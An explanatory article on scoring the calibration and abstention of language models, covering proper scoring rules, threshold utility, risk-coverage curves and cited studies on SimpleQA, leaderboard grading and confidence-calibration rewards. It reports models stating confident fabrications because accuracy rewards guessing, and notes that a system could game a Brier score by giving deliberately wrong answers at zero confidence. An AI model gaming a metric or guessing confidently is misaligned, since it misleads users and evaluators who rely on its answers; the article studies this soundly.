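# Proper scoring rules and abstention metrics for measuring the calibration of AI systems

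## Accuracy, confidence and abstention

Calibration is the agreement between how sure a forecaster is and how often it is right. A weather service is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days for which it forecast a 70% chance of rain. Researchers apply the same standard to AI systems that answer questions, especially large language models, which learn from large bodies of text to write replies to prompts. Such a system can answer many questions correctly and still be poor at estimating which of its answers are right, and users who cannot check the answers depend on those estimates.

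Researchers use two families of measures meant to capture what accuracy misses. A proper scoring rule grades the probability that a system attaches to its answer, and is designed so that a forecaster expects its best score when it reports the probability it actually believes. Abstention metrics grade whether a system that is unsure answers anyway or declines, for example by replying "I don't know".

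### A guess never loses to "I don't know"

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a system answers correctly. An abstention scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing cannot lower the score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it has no information about. Naming a random date gives it a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while abstaining guarantees zero. Over a thousand such questions, guessing would earn just under three points on average and produce about 997 false birthdays.

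Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that abstaining never maximizes a system's expected score when a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. The proof assumes that the list of possible responses is finite and that at least one of them is right. Whatever the system believes about which one that is, it must give at least one response a probability above zero of being right. That response therefore has an expected score above zero, while abstaining has an expected score of zero. The argument assumes nothing about how the model works. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that this grading also favors guessing over abstaining when a model has a search tool but the search yields no confident answer.

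OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model's accuracy was two points higher, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, here 99% for o4-mini and 48% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, about 76% for o4-mini and 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, so even the more cautious model was wrong more often than right when it answered. The figures don't show how many of the skipped questions gpt-5-thinking-mini would have got right by guessing, so the two-point gap in accuracy mixes a difference in knowledge with a difference in willingness to guess.

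### Three models with the same accuracy

Models with the same accuracy can differ in confidence, as a hypothetical example shows. Three models are given 100 questions, 50 easy and 50 hard. Each model has a 0.9 probability of getting an easy question right and a 0.2 probability of getting a hard one right. If a model answers every question, it gets 45 easy questions and 10 hard ones right on average, so all three have an expected accuracy of 55%. They differ only in their confidence, which is the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct. A model may state this probability in its reply, or a researcher may read it from the model's internals.

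Model A reports 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.2 on the hard ones. Model B reports 0.55 on every question. Model C reports 0.95 on every question.

A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of the answers with confidence p is correct. The usual summary of how far a system falls short is the expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) credits to Naeini and colleagues. The evaluator sorts the n answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

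$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Model A fills two bins, one with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.9, the other with confidence 0.2 and accuracy 0.2, so its error is 0. Model B fills a single bin, with confidence 0.55 and accuracy 0.55, and its error is also 0. Model C has confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.55, so its error is 0.40. These are expected values. In an actual run of 100 questions, chance would produce small gaps between confidence and accuracy, even for Model A.

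The measured calibration error depends on the choice of bins. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses 15 bins of equal width, a fairly fine division. Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.2 on easy questions, which it gets right 90% of the time, and 0.9 on an equal number of hard questions, which it gets right 20% of the time. With a single bin, its calibration error would be 0, because only average confidence and average accuracy are compared, and both are 0.55. With 15 bins, the error would be 0.70.

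Models A and B pass this test equally well under either binning, but users would much rather have Model A, whose confidence scores help them judge which answers to trust. Model B lacks discrimination, the degree to which right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Discrimination is commonly measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking gives 0.5. If ties count as half, Model A scores about 0.85, while Models B and C score 0.5 because each gives all its answers the same confidence.

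Model B is an extreme case of a known weakness in calibration error. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that calibration error falls to zero if every answer, right or wrong, gets the same confidence and that confidence equals overall accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after a model reasons, gives the same warning and therefore reports AUROC alongside calibration error.

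A model can also rank its answers well but be poorly calibrated. If all of Model A's confidences are halved, to 0.45 and 0.10, its AUROC stays at 0.85 because the order of the answers is unchanged, but its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.275. An evaluator with enough graded answers can correct for this by learning that an answer given at 0.45 is correct about 90% of the time, but a user who takes 0.45 at face value will discard good answers.

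### When answering pays

To say how much the difference between the models is worth, one has to put a price on errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost L points, and an abstention earn 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-L) = p(1+L) - L$$

Abstaining has an expected score of 0, so answering is better when p(1 + L) exceeds L, that is, when

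$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

At p = t the two choices are worth the same. Read the other way round, the formula gives the penalty that belongs to a chosen threshold: L = t/(1 − t). With no penalty the threshold is 0 and one should always guess, which is the case of plain accuracy. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 0.5, a penalty of 3 at 0.75, and a penalty of 9 at 0.9. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues prints a penalty of 2 for the threshold 0.75; its own formula gives 3.)

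The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimal rejection rule for pattern recognition systems, which sort inputs into classes and may reject doubtful ones. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, credit him with the cost-based version. In their formulation, rejecting an input incurs a fixed loss ε, and the system should answer when its expected loss from answering is below ε. If an error has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, the expected loss is 1 − p, so the system answers when p is above 1 − ε. This is the same threshold as before, with t = 1 − ε, and a penalty of 3 corresponds to ε = 0.25.

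A grader can also create the same incentive without negative marks. Kalai and colleagues show that penalizing errors by L is strategically equivalent to giving t for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting t from each of these scores and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer, where L = t/(1 − t). The best strategy is therefore the same on an exam that gives 75% credit for a blank as on one that deducts three points for an error.

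### What the models earn

Each model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t. The model might apply this rule itself, or an external system might withhold answers with confidence of t or lower. The threshold utility is the mean score per question at a given threshold.

At L = 1 the threshold is 0.5. Model A answers the 50 easy questions, gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and scores 40 points, or 0.40 per question. Models B and C have confidence above the threshold on every question, so each gets 55 right and 45 wrong and scores 10 points, or 0.10 per question. At L = 3 the threshold is 0.75. Model A again answers the easy half and scores 45 − 15 = 30 points. Model B's confidence of 0.55 is below the threshold on every question, so it abstains throughout and scores 0. Model C still answers everything and scores 55 − 135 = −80.

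| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, easy / hard questions | 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Accuracy when answering everything | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score per question, L = 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Score per question, L = 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score per question, L = 3 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.80 |

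Calibration protects Model B from expected losses. When a calibrated model answers with confidence above t, it is right more than a fraction t of the time, so its expected score cannot fall below zero, the score for abstaining. But to score above zero at L = 3, a model must also identify the questions it is likely to get right, which Model B cannot do. Model C is neither calibrated nor able to identify those questions, though its overconfidence is harmless at L = 1 because 0.55 and 0.95 are on the same side of the threshold.

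When Model A abstains on the hard questions, it loses the 10 correct answers it would have got by guessing. Its accuracy drops from 55% to 45%, while its wrong answers drop from 45 to 5. Ranking the three models by accuracy at L = 1 would put Model A last.

Franc and colleagues note that the cost of rejection is hard to set when errors and refusals have consequences in different units. One alternative is to cap selective risk and maximise coverage; another is to set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. They prove that the solutions to both problems have the same form as the solution to the cost-based version. In each case the system answers when the chance of error is below a threshold, abstains when it is above, and randomises at the boundary if necessary, with only the threshold differing between the problems.

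An evaluator can therefore leave L unspecified and plot selective risk against coverage, withholding the least confident answers first, to get the risk-coverage curve. For Model A, selective risk is 10% up to a coverage of one half, then climbs to 45% as the hard questions are included. For Model B the curve is flat at 45%, because the model is equally confident in every answer, so the choice of which to withhold is random. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average selective risk across all coverage levels, about 0.21 for Model A and 0.45 for Models B and C. The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so it does not reflect the overconfidence that makes Model C lose 80 points at L = 3.

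Trained systems show a contrast similar to the one between Models A and B. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it themselves or hand it to a stronger system. They counted a mathematics problem as within a model's ability if at least one of five attempts succeeded. One version of Qwen3-4B, a small model that had learned from a stronger model's explanations, chose to solve 82.4% of the problems itself and was able to solve 81.8%. These rates nearly matched, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right. Choosing at random at the same rate would have been right about 71% of the time, so the model had some ability to tell which problems it could solve. Attempting every problem, however, would have been right 81.8% of the time. A version that learned by trial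 and error, with a reward for each correct decision, was right 87.8% of the time. The parallel with Models A and B is loose because these models made yes-or-no choices rather than stating probabilities.

### Three positions

Evaluators disagree about what should replace accuracy. Some hold that a proper scoring rule, applied to a system's stated probabilities, captures every difference that matters between Models A, B and C. Others hold that evaluators must score abstention directly, because a system can choose poorly when to abstain even if its probabilities are good. A third group, including Kalai and colleagues, would use open rubrics, which state in the question how errors and abstentions will count, so that the system can adjust its caution to the penalty.

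## The case that a proper scoring rule is enough

Those who would score only a system's probabilities agree that abstention matters. They argue that the decision to abstain belongs to whoever bears the consequences of an error, who needs only an answer and an honest probability that it is right. A good score for the probability would then account for every decision that someone might base on it. A theorem about scoring rules makes this argument more precise but also reveals a gap in it.

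### Honest reports

A scoring rule takes a stated probability q that an answer is right and an outcome z, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and returns a penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, start from the problem of getting an agent to reveal what it believes. A rule is proper if an agent that believes the probability is p minimizes its expected penalty by reporting q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

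The Brier score is the squared difference (q − z)². Its expected value for an answer that is right with probability p is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$
$$= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The report q appears only in the first term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

Some natural penalties fail this test, including the plain distance between q and z. If p is 0.7, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a report of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.30, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives a stranger case. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. A forecaster who gives each color a probability of 1/3 has a total distance of 4/3 from the truth. One who gives each color a probability of 0 has a total distance of 1 whichever ball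 comes out, even though one of the colors was certain to be drawn. Squared distances put the two forecasters in the right order, with totals of 2/3 and 1.

The two terms of the expected Brier score also measure different things, as the first penalizes misreporting and the second penalizes not knowing. Here p is the fraction of answers at a given confidence that are right. Model A reports its confidence correctly, so its score comes only from the second term: 0.9 × 0.1 on the easy questions and 0.2 × 0.8 on the hard ones, which averages to 0.125. Model B's expected score is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 on every question. Model C's is the same 0.2475 plus (0.95 − 0.55)² = 0.16 for overconfidence, or 0.4075. The Brier score therefore separates all three models, whereas calibration error could not separate A from B and AUROC could not separate B from C.

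A proper scoring rule also needs no bins. The model with low confidence on easy questions and high confidence on hard ones had a calibration error of 0 or 0.70 depending on the bins, but its Brier score is 0.615 however the answers are grouped. The choice of bins is part of a wider problem with estimating calibration from limited data. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* reports that the usual estimators of calibration error are biased and do not converge to the true value as data accumulate. It uses proper scores to construct upper bounds on calibration error that can be estimated more reliably.

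### Scores as collections of decisions

Infinitely many scoring rules are proper, and propriety alone is no reason to care about a squared error. Levinstein argues that a probability is valuable because people act on it.

In his example, someone decides whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day is 2 units worse than leaving it at home, and going without it on a wet day is 3 units worse than carrying it. Carrying it is therefore the better choice when the probability of rain exceeds 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. One can judge a rain forecast by the loss from the choice it leads to, which is 0 for the right choice, 2 units for carrying the umbrella on a dry day and 3 for going without it on a wet one. Dividing the two nonzero losses by their sum gives 0.4 and 0.6, which are t and 1 − t for the threshold t = 0.4.

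Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, call this kind of score elementary. For a decision with threshold t, it is

$$S_t(q,z) = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } z=0 \text{ and } q>t,\\ 1-t & \text{if } z=1 \text{ and } q\le t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first line is the penalty for acting when one should have held back, and the second is the penalty for holding back when one should have acted. An elementary score is proper but not strictly proper. At a threshold of 0.5, reports of 0.55 and 0.95 lead to the same action and get the same score, so a forecaster who believes 0.55 loses nothing by reporting 0.95.

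Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, introduced a method of comparing forecasters that includes every proper scoring rule and every simple choice between two actions as special cases. Ehm and colleagues, who trace the result back to work by Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966, write it as a mixture. Apart from some technical conditions, any proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event has the form

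$$S(q,z) = \int_0^1 S_t(q,z)\,dH(t),$$

where H gives each threshold a weight of zero or more. A proper scoring rule is thus a weighted sum of the losses from many yes-or-no decisions, one for each threshold. Giving every threshold a weight of 2 yields the Brier score. When the event fails to occur, the decisions with thresholds below q went wrong, and their losses add up to

$$2\int_0^q t\,dt = q^2.$$

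When the event occurs, the decisions with thresholds above q went wrong, and

$$2\int_q^1 (1-t)\,dt = (1-q)^2.$$

Other weightings produce other proper rules, including log loss.

The mixture also explains why the Brier score is strictly proper although none of its components is. Suppose the true probability is p and the forecaster reports a higher value q. For any threshold t between the two, the report triggers an action that is not worth taking, with an expected loss of t − p. Integrating these losses from p to q with a weight of 2 gives (q − p)², the expected penalty for misreporting in the two-line proof. The same calculation works for a report that is too low. Since every threshold has positive weight, every misreport leads to wrong decisions that count toward the score. Levinstein gives the general condition that a rule is strictly proper if the weight is positive almost everywhere.

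This explains why accuracy should be measured with a strictly proper rule, a question that had troubled philosophers who value accurate beliefs for their own sake. Their arguments need such a rule, but the idea of closeness to the truth does not exclude plain distance, which is not proper. Levinstein argues that if a belief matters because of the choices that follow from it, a rational agent who does not yet know which choices she will face will evaluate her beliefs with a proper rule. The rule will be strictly proper, he adds, if she considers every threshold possible. His argument assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, that her actions do not affect the event, and that she attaches no value to holding the belief itself.

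Ehm and colleagues also conclude that if one forecast does at least as well as another at every threshold, it does at least as well under every proper scoring rule, because the rules differ only in how they weight the thresholds. They recommend plotting the average elementary score against the threshold, in what they call a Murphy diagram, to show whether a comparison depends on the choice of rule.

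### Averaging the score for abstention

A user who accepts or rejects an AI system's answer faces the same problem as the person with the umbrella. Accepting is the action, and the event is that the answer is right. Multiplying the three values of the threshold utility (1, −t/(1 − t) and 0) by 1 − t gives

$$1-t \text{ for right}, \qquad -t \text{ for wrong}, \qquad 0 \text{ for abstaining.}$$

The rescaling puts right and wrong answers one point apart at every threshold, just as dividing by 5 standardized the umbrella losses, without changing which choice is better. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that the threshold utility is the elementary score apart from scaling and a term that depends only on correctness. In the rescaled version, an answer earns z(1 − t) − S_t(s, z), where s is the system's confidence. The first term is what a user who knew which answers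 were right would earn by accepting those and rejecting the rest. The second is the loss from having to rely on the stated confidence.

The next step is simple arithmetic based on the theorem, not a result quoted from these papers. Suppose the system answers when s exceeds t, and average the rescaled score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, each counting equally. A right answer earns

$$\int_0^s (1-t)\,dt = s - \frac{s^2}{2},$$

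and a wrong answer earns

$$-\int_0^s t\,dt = -\frac{s^2}{2}.$$

Both results equal ½[z − (s − z)²], as one can check by setting z to 1 and then to 0. Averaging over all the questions gives

$$\text{average abstention score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{accuracy} - \text{Brier score}).$$

Accuracy here means accuracy when the system gives an answer to every question and a threshold then decides which answers to withhold. The same arithmetic gives these values for the three models:

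| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Brier score | 0.125 | 0.2475 | 0.4075 |
| Average abstention score | 0.2125 | 0.15125 | 0.07125 |

Adding up the scores across thresholds directly gives the same figures. Model B answers everything at thresholds below 0.55 and scores 0.55 − t per question, which adds up to 0.55²/2 = 0.15125. Model C scores the same up to 0.55 but keeps answering until the threshold reaches 0.95. Between 0.55 and 0.95 it loses a total of 0.4²/2 = 0.08, which is the difference between the two models in the table.

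The order of the three models does not depend on weighting the thresholds equally. Below 0.2, all three answer everything and score the same. Above 0.2, Model A drops the hard questions and moves ahead. Above 0.55, Model B stops answering while Model C keeps losing points. Since Model A is never behind Model B and Model B is never behind Model C, no proper scoring rule can reverse the order.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version. They take the unscaled threshold utility, in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), and add it up over thresholds with any continuous, non-negative weights w(t) that keep the sum finite. An honest report of confidence then earns at least as much as any other, and an answer with a higher probability of being right never earns less than one with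 a lower probability. Setting w(t) = 1 − t gives the average above, and equal weights give the Behavioral Alignment Score that Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) present in *BAS*.

### One recorded threshold against all of them

An evaluation that records only whether a system answered or abstained captures its behavior at a single threshold. Advocates of proper scoring say this discards information, and the results for the three models support that view. Models B and C have the same record at a threshold of 0.5, even though Model C would lose 80 points at a threshold of 0.75 and Model B would lose nothing. The record doesn't show that difference, but their Brier scores already do.

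The loss of information also affects users who would penalize errors differently from the evaluator. Suppose Model A takes the test at a threshold of 0.75 and leaves the hard questions blank. A user who only wants suggestions might deduct just a tenth of a point for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at about 0.09. For that user, each withheld answer was worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12 points, so the 50 blanks lose 6 points. A user who deducts 19 points for an error has a threshold of 0.95 and should not accept Model A's answers even on the easy questions, where each answer has an expected loss of one point. This user can't tell that from the answers alone. If Model A had given an answer and an honest probability for every question, both users could have applied their own thresholds afterwards.

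OpenAI's comparison of two models on SimpleQA has the same gap. If the newer model had given an answer and a probability even on the questions where it abstained, an evaluator could have calculated the results at any threshold from a single run.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) makes the corresponding case outside language models, for systems that sort patients or defendants into two groups. Evaluators often don't know exactly how serious each kind of error will be for a system's users. Where users can make each decision independently, the paper recommends a score that averages over decision thresholds, such as the Brier score or log loss. Where users can act on only a fixed number of cases, as when a hospital allocates intensive-care beds, ranking matters more, and the paper recommends measures such as AUROC.

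They also used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, to see which measures researchers use. Accuracy was the most common measure at the two conferences not about health, where more than half of the papers used it. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss. Medical statisticians had objected that the Brier score averages over thresholds that no clinician would use. Flores and colleagues reply that an evaluator can average over only the plausible range.

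All of this depends on somebody applying the threshold correctly. Flores and colleagues assume a decision-maker who treats the system's output as a probability and sets the threshold by the cost ratio. The formula for the average abstention score rests on the same assumption, since in it the system answers exactly when s exceeds t. The score therefore describes what a user or an external filter could achieve with the stated probabilities. A language model that decides for itself when to say "I don't know" might follow a different rule, and its Brier score would not reveal this.

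### Accuracy has to be reported too

The claim that a proper scoring rule captures everything is too strong if taken literally, because the formula contains accuracy as well as the Brier score. Schervish's theorem compares forecasts of the same event, such as two weather services' forecasts of the same rain. But two language models may give different answers to a question, and each then states the probability that its own answer is right. The model that gives worse answers therefore has a different forecasting problem, which may be easier.

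A mirror image of Model A would be right on 10% of one half of the questions and 80% of the other half, and would report exactly those probabilities. Its Brier score would be 0.125, the same as Model A's, because the score treats a 10% chance of being right like a 10% chance of being wrong. But its accuracy would be 45%, and its average abstention score would be 0.1625, against Model A's 0.2125. The Brier score measures how well each model predicts whether its answers are right, not how often they are right. A system could even earn a perfect Brier score by deliberately giving only wrong answers and reporting a confidence of 0 in each.

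The repair costs little. An evaluator can report accuracy beside the Brier score, or subtract one from the other. Once the system has chosen its answer, no report of confidence can change whether it is right, so the difference between accuracy and Brier score is still strictly proper as a score for confidence. It also rewards better answers. If an answer is right with probability p and the system reports p, the expected difference is

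$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

which rises with p. The system does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its probability honestly.

### A training reward of the same form

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use this quantity to train language models. The usual reinforcement learning for reasoning models rewards correctness alone, and so favors guessing just as accuracy does. They ask the model for a confidence q as well and set the reward to

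$$R = z - (q-z)^2.$$

A right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one −q², which is twice the average abstention score for a single answer. A model that maximizes this reward therefore also maximizes its average abstention score across users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even though the reward contains no abstentions. Damani and colleagues instead build the reward by combining a correctness term with a proper score, and they prove that the combination rewards both honest confidence and the answer most likely to be right.

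Their proof does not extend to every proper rule. With log loss in place of the squared error, a model whose best answer has a 20% chance of being right would get an expected reward of about −0.30 for giving that answer and reporting 20% confidence. It could get 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. The squared error avoids this because it never exceeds 1, the reward for being right. Tan and colleagues show that if one multiplies the squared error by a factor k, the guarantee holds only for k up to 1, the value that Damani and colleagues use.

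Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They compared the resulting model with the original, with a model trained on correctness alone, and with that correctness-trained model combined with a separate classifier trained to predict whether its answers were right. They also used six other question sets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The average abstention scores in the table come from applying the formula to their rounded results.

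| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Brier | Average abstention score | Six other sets: accuracy | Brier | Average abstention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | −0.07 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.13 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Correctness reward, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.21 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.18 |

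On HotpotQA, the new reward lowered accuracy by about one point and cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. The original model's average is below zero, so users with evenly spread thresholds would have done better, on average, to ignore it. On the six other datasets, training for correctness alone raised accuracy slightly but made the model less useful by this measure, because its confidence estimates got worse. This comparison slightly favors the new reward, because the model trained for correctness alone was not trained to state its confidence. The version with a classifier is a fairer comparison, and it matched the new method on HotpotQA and did worse only on unfamiliar questions.

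The new reward did less well in mathematics. When the model was trained and tested on mathematical problems, its Brier score was 0.17 with the new reward, 0.15 with the classifier and 0.28 with the correctness reward alone. Accuracy was about 73% for all three. Adding a short preliminary round of training on worked examples lowered the new method's Brier score to 0.14, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

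Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the prompt, which asked the model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Damani and colleagues found that adding this step to the model with the correctness reward lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the model with the new reward raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09. They also report that calibration error outside the training subject often remained high, and that the model could still be very confident in two contradictory answers to the same question.

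Later work has built on the reward, with mixed results. *RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the same formula and adds the confidence that a model states during its reasoning. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that a similar reward failed on the larger Qwen3-14B. Over 437 training steps, the model's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy moved between 0.69 and 0.81. Ordinary training on examples, from the same starting point, reduced calibration error to 0.031. The paper cautions that these runs were only lightly tuned. Even so, the result shows that a reward can have the right optimum and still fail to move a model towards it.

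*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) compares Damani and colleagues' method with one that trains a model for particular confidence targets. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the two had similar error rates at the same coverage, but Damani and colleagues' method could not reach the lowest levels of coverage, where a system answers only the few questions it is surest of. Setting a threshold afterwards works only if the stated probabilities separate those questions from the rest, and in this experiment they did not separate them well enough for the most cautious users.

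## The case for scoring abstention separately

On 11 November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, none declined to answer, and the quoted replies gave no indication of how likely they were to be right.

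Most people who ask a language model a question get either prose or a refusal, with no confidence score to which they could apply their own threshold. The model has already decided whether its confidence is high enough to answer, a decision that advocates of proper scoring would leave to the user. Those who want to score abstention separately argue that an evaluation should grade this decision because users see only its result.

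### What a test of probabilities cannot show

Suppose a chat product runs on Model A and never asks for its confidence. Out of 100 questions, one copy of the model might decline the hard ones and give 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, while another copy answers everything and gets 55 right and 45 wrong. If an evaluator then requires an answer and a probability for every question, both copies report the same confidences and get the same accuracy, Brier score and average abstention score. Because neither copy can decline during the test, the results don't show that users of the second copy will read nine times as many false answers.

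An advocate of proper scoring can reply that the developer should add a filter that prompts for the confidence in the background and withholds doubtful answers. This would make the two copies equivalent. But the filter would then be part of the product, and an outsider could check whether it exists and works only by asking the product questions and counting the refusals.

Kalai and colleagues raise a similar objection to the calibration error that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) publish alongside accuracy on its 2,500 expert-level questions. Like the Brier score, this error is 0 for a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence, even though the model invents every answer. A model that is always right but always states 0% confidence would have an error of 100% without inventing anything. They argue that in many applications, withholding an answer may be better than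 giving it with low confidence, particularly for users who disregard such warnings. They do not show how many users do so.

### What benchmarks reward

Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and finished models. If no benchmark rewards a model for declining to answer, a change that makes it decline more often will make it look worse. When Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models withhold answers that a second attempt did not confirm, both errors and accuracy fell, so a developer judging by accuracy would have rejected the change.

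To see how common this kind of grading is, they examined ten evaluations from four popular leaderboards, mostly using versions from June 2025.

| Leaderboard | Evaluations | Credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, Omni-MATH | None |
| HELM Capabilities | WildBench | Partial |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | MMLU-Pro, GPQA and IFEval again; BBH, MATH (level 5), MuSR | None |
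| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | HLE | None |

Nine of the ten give essentially no credit for an admission of ignorance. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams with no option to decline. SWE-bench asks for repairs to real software and treats a faulty repair and an expression of uncertainty alike. The exception is WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale, and even there a fabrication may do better than "I don't know". A reply that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. (A hallucination, in this literature, is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence.)

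Ten evaluations are a small sample, and the leaderboards do not represent all existing evaluations. HELM contains hundreds of tests, including one on social bias where "unknown" is often correct. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. But the argument is about the tests that developers care about, and these ten are the ones they advertise. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro included results on GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE, and OpenAI has published results on all three.

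Some of the evaluations also use language models as graders. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such graders sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, which further increases the reward for guessing.

Kalai and colleagues argue that rising accuracy alone won't eliminate hallucinations, because some questions have no answer that a model could find. They also argue that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can always decline to answer.

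### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's published comparison of o4-mini with a newer, more cautious model did not show how much of the accuracy gap came from caution and how much from lack of knowledge. Kalai and colleagues reran o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They first gave the models only the question, then asked again, telling them to guess when unsure because errors would not be penalized.

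| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini is 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes 3.7 times as many errors. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. The original accuracy gap therefore came from GPT-5-mini's abstentions, not from a lack of knowledge.

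The two runs also allow a rough estimate of how accurate GPT-5-mini's withheld answers would have been. When told to guess, it answered a further 61.7% of the questions but got only a further 5.8% right, so about 9% of the extra answers were correct, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. This estimate assumes that it did equally well on the other questions in both runs. If so, the extra guesses are worth having only for a user who deducts less than about a tenth of a point for an error. GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it would have answered incorrectly, but the accuracy metric treated every refusal as a failure.

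### Net score and the risk-coverage curve

The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. It equals the threshold utility at a threshold of 0.5. When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini has a net score of −56 on a scale from −100 to 100, and GPT-5-mini has −5, even though o4-mini is more accurate.

If a system has coverage κ and selective risk r, its right answers make up κ(1 − r) of all questions and its wrong answers κr. As a fraction, the net score is therefore

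$$\kappa(1-r) - \kappa r = \kappa(1-2r).$$

The score is positive only if fewer than half of the answers given are wrong. Neither model met this condition on SimpleQA, so a system that declined every question would have scored higher than both. For a system that meets it, answering more questions at the same risk raises the score.

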